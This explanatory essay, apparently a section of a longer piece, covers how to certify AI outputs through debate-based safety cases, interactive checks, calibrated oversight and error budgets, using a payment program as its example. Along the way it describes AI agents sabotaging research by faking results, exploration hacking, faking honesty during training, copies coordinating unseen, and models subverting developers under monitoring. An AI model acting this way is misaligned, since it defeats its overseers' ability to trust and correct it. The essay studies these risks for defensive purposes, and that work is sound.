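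Answer keys can also miss errors in a solution or contain errors themselves. In a trial with recent olympiad problems, Elasky and colleagues found that models often reached the right final answer through nonsensical steps. A judge who rejected such a solution for its reasoning would have been marked wrong. When they ran debates on another set of programming problems, the critics' arguments exposed tests that didn't match the written task.

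For tasks without an answer key, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest comparing the weaker judge's choices with those of a stronger AI model kept out of training. But if the stronger model had read the same outdated documentation as everyone else, it would also choose W.

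## What would a certificate have to show before an output is used?

The engineer now has to decide whether to release the winner, W. A win before a judge is only part of the evidence for that decision. In industries such as aviation and nuclear power, companies bring the evidence together in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

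A safety case starts from one broad claim, such as "W is safe enough to process the company's payments". The writer breaks this into narrower claims until evidence can support each one directly. For W, these might be that it always charges the right amount and that the company can restore the old version within minutes. The case also lists defeaters, which are statements that would undermine the evidence if true. One defeater for the claim about amounts is "The library's documentation is out of date", so the engineer has to rule it out or explain why it wouldn't matter.

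### A safety case built on debate

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, worked out how such an argument might go for an AI system trained through debate. They call it a sketch because much of the evidence doesn't exist yet. The system is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The main danger they examine is that it sabotages the research, for example by faking results. The agent works in an offline data centre for about 12 hours on a task that would take a person one to two weeks. It then returns something like a research paper, and the company resets the data centre. The argument that this setup is safe rests on four claims.

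#### The agent has learned to play the game well

Training should bring the debaters close to a global equilibrium, where neither could gain much by changing its policy. If further training brings little improvement, the debaters have settled into a pattern of play, but it may not be a good one. Buhl and colleagues worry most about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy so that training can't reinforce it. A debater might hold back a strong counterargument so that people never learn about it.

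The safety case therefore needs an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the models aren't passing up high rewards by leaving strategies untried. One idea is to freeze the prover and keep training the estimator against it. If the prover's reward doesn't fall much, Buhl and colleagues would count that as evidence that the prover wasn't exploration hacking. But they don't know how to get a robust guarantee, and they call this a major gap.

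#### Playing well means answering correctly

Nobody can check all the agent's answers against the truth, so the safety case relies on comparing debate with an imaginary process in which a human judge sees every branch of every possible argument and counterargument. The safety case needs a proof that debate gives nearly the same answers as this process, which requires a protocol that defeats obfuscated arguments. Buhl and colleagues had in mind prover-estimator debate, which works only for stable arguments. The safety case also needs reasons to believe that the imaginary process is mostly right.

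A certificate could be wrong even if the judges are careful. A debater might use a word in different senses in different parts of an argument. For example, "processed" could mean "charged" in one place and "recorded" in another. If each judge sees only one small part, none of them will notice the change.

The process also needs good human input, which Buhl and colleagues expect to be one of the hardest parts of the case. Random mistakes by the judges should average out over many training debates, so the concern is systematic error. People may be wrong about the question, and the AI model that would usually stand in for the human judge may be wrong, perhaps deliberately, about what people would decide. Trial debates in mathematics or other fields with known answers could measure people's errors, though the results might not carry over to fields where the answers aren't known.

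#### Training continues during use

An agent that was honest in training may behave differently in use, either because the tasks have changed or because it was only faking honesty. The company therefore keeps putting the agent's answers and actions through debate and regularly retrains it with the same rewards as before. If this works, the agent's error rate stays below a chosen limit $\varepsilon$.

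#### A few errors do little harm

Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error does as much harm as possible. They then argue that sabotage would take at least $Z$ bad actions, more than the agent can fit into one run. As an extra check on the final paper, a version of the model trained for this purpose debates it several times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time.

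Suppose a run has 200 actions, the error rate is 1 percent, and sabotage requires 10 bad actions. The agent takes two bad actions per run on average. If errors are independent, only about 4 runs in 100,000 contain 10 or more. But an agent that takes 10 bad actions in one run out of five and none in the other four has the same average. The argument therefore works only if there is reason to believe that errors don't bunch together. Resetting the data centre makes it harder to coordinate across runs, though Buhl and colleagues note that copies of the same system might coordinate without communicating.

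### Why a low average does not certify W

The debate safety case applies only to low-stakes settings, where a small number of decisions can do only a small amount of damage. Let $\rho$ be the most harm a single decision can do, $k$ the number of decisions between updates, $T$ the total number of decisions, and $\varepsilon'$ the error rate that remains after successful debate training. Compared with a perfectly aligned system, the total loss then grows no faster than

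$$\rho k \sqrt{T} + \rho\, \varepsilon' T,$$

up to a constant factor. Dividing by $T$ gives the average loss per decision, $\rho k/\sqrt{T} + \rho\,\varepsilon'$. The first term comes from the delay in correcting the agent, and it fades with long use. The second doesn't, because retraining with the same rewards can't remove errors that those rewards miss.

If the agent answers 10,000 small research questions with an error rate of 1 percent, about 100 answers are wrong. That may be acceptable if each one wastes an afternoon. But if W is one of the 10,000 outputs, it could be among the 100 wrong ones, and retraining the agent later would not return the customers' money. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that their case does not hold where a few errors can do great harm. For such settings they suggest, among other things, applying the checks to candidate actions before the agent carries any of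 them out. They conclude that even for low-stakes settings the argument "is not strong with current techniques".

### Accepting one claim after a series of checks

A guarantee for a single decision has to limit the chance of accepting that particular claim if it is false. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives conditions under which a person questioning one language model can get such a guarantee. The person chooses what to check, the model supplies the details, and the person carries out the check. The person accepts the claim once enough checks have passed to reach a threshold fixed in advance, and rejects it if any check fails or the allotted rounds run out first. Questions that only ask for clarification don't count as checks.

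Zhang and colleagues call a review $(\delta, \gamma)$-certified if the chance of accepting a false claim is at most $\delta$ and the chance of rejecting a true one, when the model is honest, is at most $\gamma$. The limit on false claims holds however the model chooses its answers, and the rounds don't have to be independent. Both limits depend on two figures that someone has to supply for each task: how often a check can pass a false claim, and how often the person carrying out a check makes a mistake.

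For example, suppose a model multiplies two large tables of numbers, $A$ and $B$, and returns $C$. A person can check the result by picking a random list $r$ of zeros and ones and comparing $A(Br)$ with $Cr$, which takes much less work than multiplying the tables. If $C$ is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time, so a wrong table passes five independent checks with probability at most $1/32$, or about 3 percent. If the person makes a mistake in 1 percent of checks, a correct table still passes all five about 95 percent of the time.

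Other tasks are much less suited to this. In another example from Zhang and colleagues, an organiser checks a conference timetable for conflicts by picking one of its requirements at random. With 100 requirements and one conflict, each check has a 1 percent chance of finding it. The organiser would need 299 random checks to get the chance of accepting the faulty timetable below 5 percent, but only 100 checks to go through every requirement once. If each check also had a 1 percent chance of wrongly failing a requirement that was met, a correct timetable would pass all 299 checks only about 5 percent of the time.

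W is more like the timetable than the tables. A random test payment exposes a fault only as often as the fault occurs, which may be once in a million payments. Until someone finds a check with a good chance of exposing any fault in W, the engineer can't get a useful guarantee this way.

Zhang and colleagues tested the procedure only with AI models. A second model took the person's role, and the questions came from GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam. For some pairs of models, but not others, the answers accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest. When the researchers told the first model to defend a wrong answer, the second rejected most of its defences. These tests can't show how often a person would make mistakes, which is one of the two figures the guarantee needs.

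### Becoming more cautious after a failure

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, propose a method that doesn't need to know in advance how reliable the overseers are. An AI agent considers several actions and gives each one a score, $U(a)$. One of the options is always a cautious baseline, $a_0$, such as keeping the current software. Several weaker overseers also score every action, and the penalty for an action is the total difference between their scores for it and their scores for the baseline:

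$$\Delta(a) = \sum_i \big|q_i(a) - q_i(a_0)\big|.$$

The agent takes the action with the highest $U(a) - \lambda\,\Delta(a)$, where $\lambda$ sets the level of caution. Suppose releasing W has a score of 10 and a penalty of 4, releasing X has a score of 7 and a penalty of 1, and keeping the current software has a score of zero. The agent releases W if $\lambda$ is below 1, releases X if $\lambda$ is between 1 and 7, and keeps the current software if $\lambda$ is above 7.

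After each decision, the company records a loss $\ell_t$ from 0 for no harm to 1 for a failure, and updates the level of caution:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha),$$

where $\alpha$ is the loss rate that the company will tolerate and $\eta$ is the step size. With $\alpha$ at 5 percent, one failure raises $\lambda$ as much as 19 harmless decisions lower it. Adding up the updates over $T$ decisions gives

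$$\text{average loss} = \alpha + \frac{\lambda_T - \lambda_0}{\eta T}.$$

If $\lambda$ gets high enough, the agent always chooses the baseline, and $\lambda$ falls again as long as the baseline does no harm. So $\lambda$ can't rise without limit, and the second term can't stay above zero in the long run. If $\lambda$ starts at 0, $\eta$ is 0.1, and the agent always chooses the baseline when $\lambda$ is above 5, the average loss is at most about 10 percent after 1,000 decisions and 5.5 percent after 10,000. This bound holds even if an adversary chooses the tasks. This way of updating $\lambda$ comes from conformal methods, which adjust a threshold in response to observed errors without assuming anything about how the cases are distributed.

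The assumptions are harder to meet for payment software. The baseline has to be safe, but the current version may have a security hole. At least one overseer has to score a harmful action differently from the baseline, because otherwise the action's penalty is zero and no value of $\lambda$ can rule it out. The company also has to observe the losses. If W's rounding fault went unnoticed for a year, the company would record the release as harmless and $\lambda$ would fall.

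Overman and Bayati tested the method on a modified version of SWE-bench, a benchmark in which AI systems fix real software problems. Weaker overseers constrained a stronger agent that was working against them. On MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games that track unethical behaviour, the method substantially reduced violations without sacrificing the agent's reward. In both cases, the violation rate closely matched the target. As in the debate safety case, the guarantee covers only the average over many decisions, so a company that tolerates a 5 percent loss rate could meet its target even if W were one of the failures.

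### An error budget for W

Suppose the engineer has chosen W and tests it against 300 newly written versions. The certificate is to state that W is sound and that at most 1 percent of new versions would beat it. It could be wrong because of:

- **Noise.** Random variation in the judgements may decide one of the 300 matches wrongly. The engineer allows 5 percent for this.
- **Sampling.** More than 1 percent of new versions may beat W, but none of them happened to be among the 300. The engineer allows another 5 percent.
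- **Systematic error.** The judge may reliably prefer a faulty version, as with W's rounding. Call the chance of this $b$.

The chance of a wrong certificate is at most the sum of these:

$$0.05 + 0.05 + b.$$

The sum excludes the 1 percent of new versions that may still beat W, because that 1 percent is part of what the certificate states. The table shows what happens if the engineer sets much stricter limits. Its numbers of judgements come from the earlier Hoeffding calculation, with a lead of 0.10.

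| | First test | Stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| New versions that may still beat W | 1% | 0.1% |
| Rivals sampled | 300 | 6,908 |
| Judgements in all | 522,000 | about 22 million |
| Allowance for noise | 5% | 0.1% |
| Allowance for sampling | 5% | 0.1% |
| Systematic error | $b$ | $b$ |
| Total chance of error | 10% + $b$ | 0.2% + $b$ |

The stricter test takes about 40 times as many judgements and does not change $b$. Until someone measures $b$, it could be as high as 100 percent, so neither total has a useful upper limit.

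To estimate $b$, the company could audit 300 earlier winners that the same judge chose in the same way. If all 300 were sound, it could say with 95 percent confidence that $b$ is at most about 1 percent. Including the 5 percent chance that this conclusion is wrong, the total for the first test would be 16 percent. The audit has to cover winners rather than ordinary outputs because, in the earlier example, a blind spot that affected 1 percent of versions affected 63 percent of winners chosen from 100 versions.

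Auditing 300 programs thoroughly is also the kind of work comparison was supposed to avoid. Using records of past releases would take less work, since some faults come to light in use, but a program whose faults nobody noticed would count as a success. Neither source helps much if W is unlike the company's earlier software.

### What the certificate has to state

The certificate must make clear what the engineer tested and what they assumed before another person can rely on it. The examples here are for W.

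| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Task | Process card payments on the library versions that the company's servers run |
| Candidate pool | Eight versions by one AI system, all from the same instructions |
| Judge | The reviewers or AI model, the question they answered and the documents they could see |
| Margin | W beats each listed rival with probability at least 0.60 |
| Search for rivals | 300 new versions by the same system, and one critic that found the better rival in 45 of 50 known cases |
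| Error rate | At most 10 percent for noise and sampling, plus the rate of systematic error |
| Grounds for trusting the judge | An audit of earlier winners, and tests of W that don't rely on the documentation |

Leaving an entry out of the certificate can make a weak result look strong. If the certificate omits the search for rivals, a reader might take "W beat every rival" to cover versions that nobody wrote. If it omits the task, the company might keep relying on the certificate after updating the library on its servers, although the update could change how W rounds payments.

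The last entry is the hardest to fill in, and a higher margin can't replace it. In the rounding example, one test payment with a fraction of a cent, run on the company's own servers, would have been better evidence than thousands more comparisons.

### Do AI developers certify outputs this way?

No AI developer appears to have published a safety case that relies on debate or pairwise selection. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines focus on alignment training, containment and monitoring, and don't cover the use of a model after training. The blogger thezvi's item-by-item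 outline of the proposal in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* includes neither debate nor pairwise selection. He welcomes the proposal but doubts that following all of it would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI.

The proposal includes a kind of debate between people. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for a Chinese financial news site, someone from another team has to look for holes in the safety case, estimate the risk independently, and write a dissenting report. The training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the training run. This debate is about the whole run, not whether one output is better than another.

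By November 2026, OpenAI had introduced safety cases as part of its own process. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes protection through alignment, sandboxing, safeguards that block harmful actions, and monitoring. The same month, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, whose first assessments would be "complementing our safety cases", as thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports. One of them is Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether AI systems secretly work against their developers. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that developers must be able to make:

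- Training didn't reward the model for subverting its developers.
- Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency to do so.
- The model never attempted it while the company was using it internally.
- Monitoring would detect reasoning aimed at subversion.

None of these claims depends on debate or pairwise selection, and W could still contain an unintentional mistake even if all four were true. But OpenAI's proposal addresses systematic judge error in training. It recommends adjusting graders, the programs or models that score a model's work, to penalise attempts to exploit the training environment. That may reduce the errors a model learns to exploit, but a company would still have to measure how many remain.
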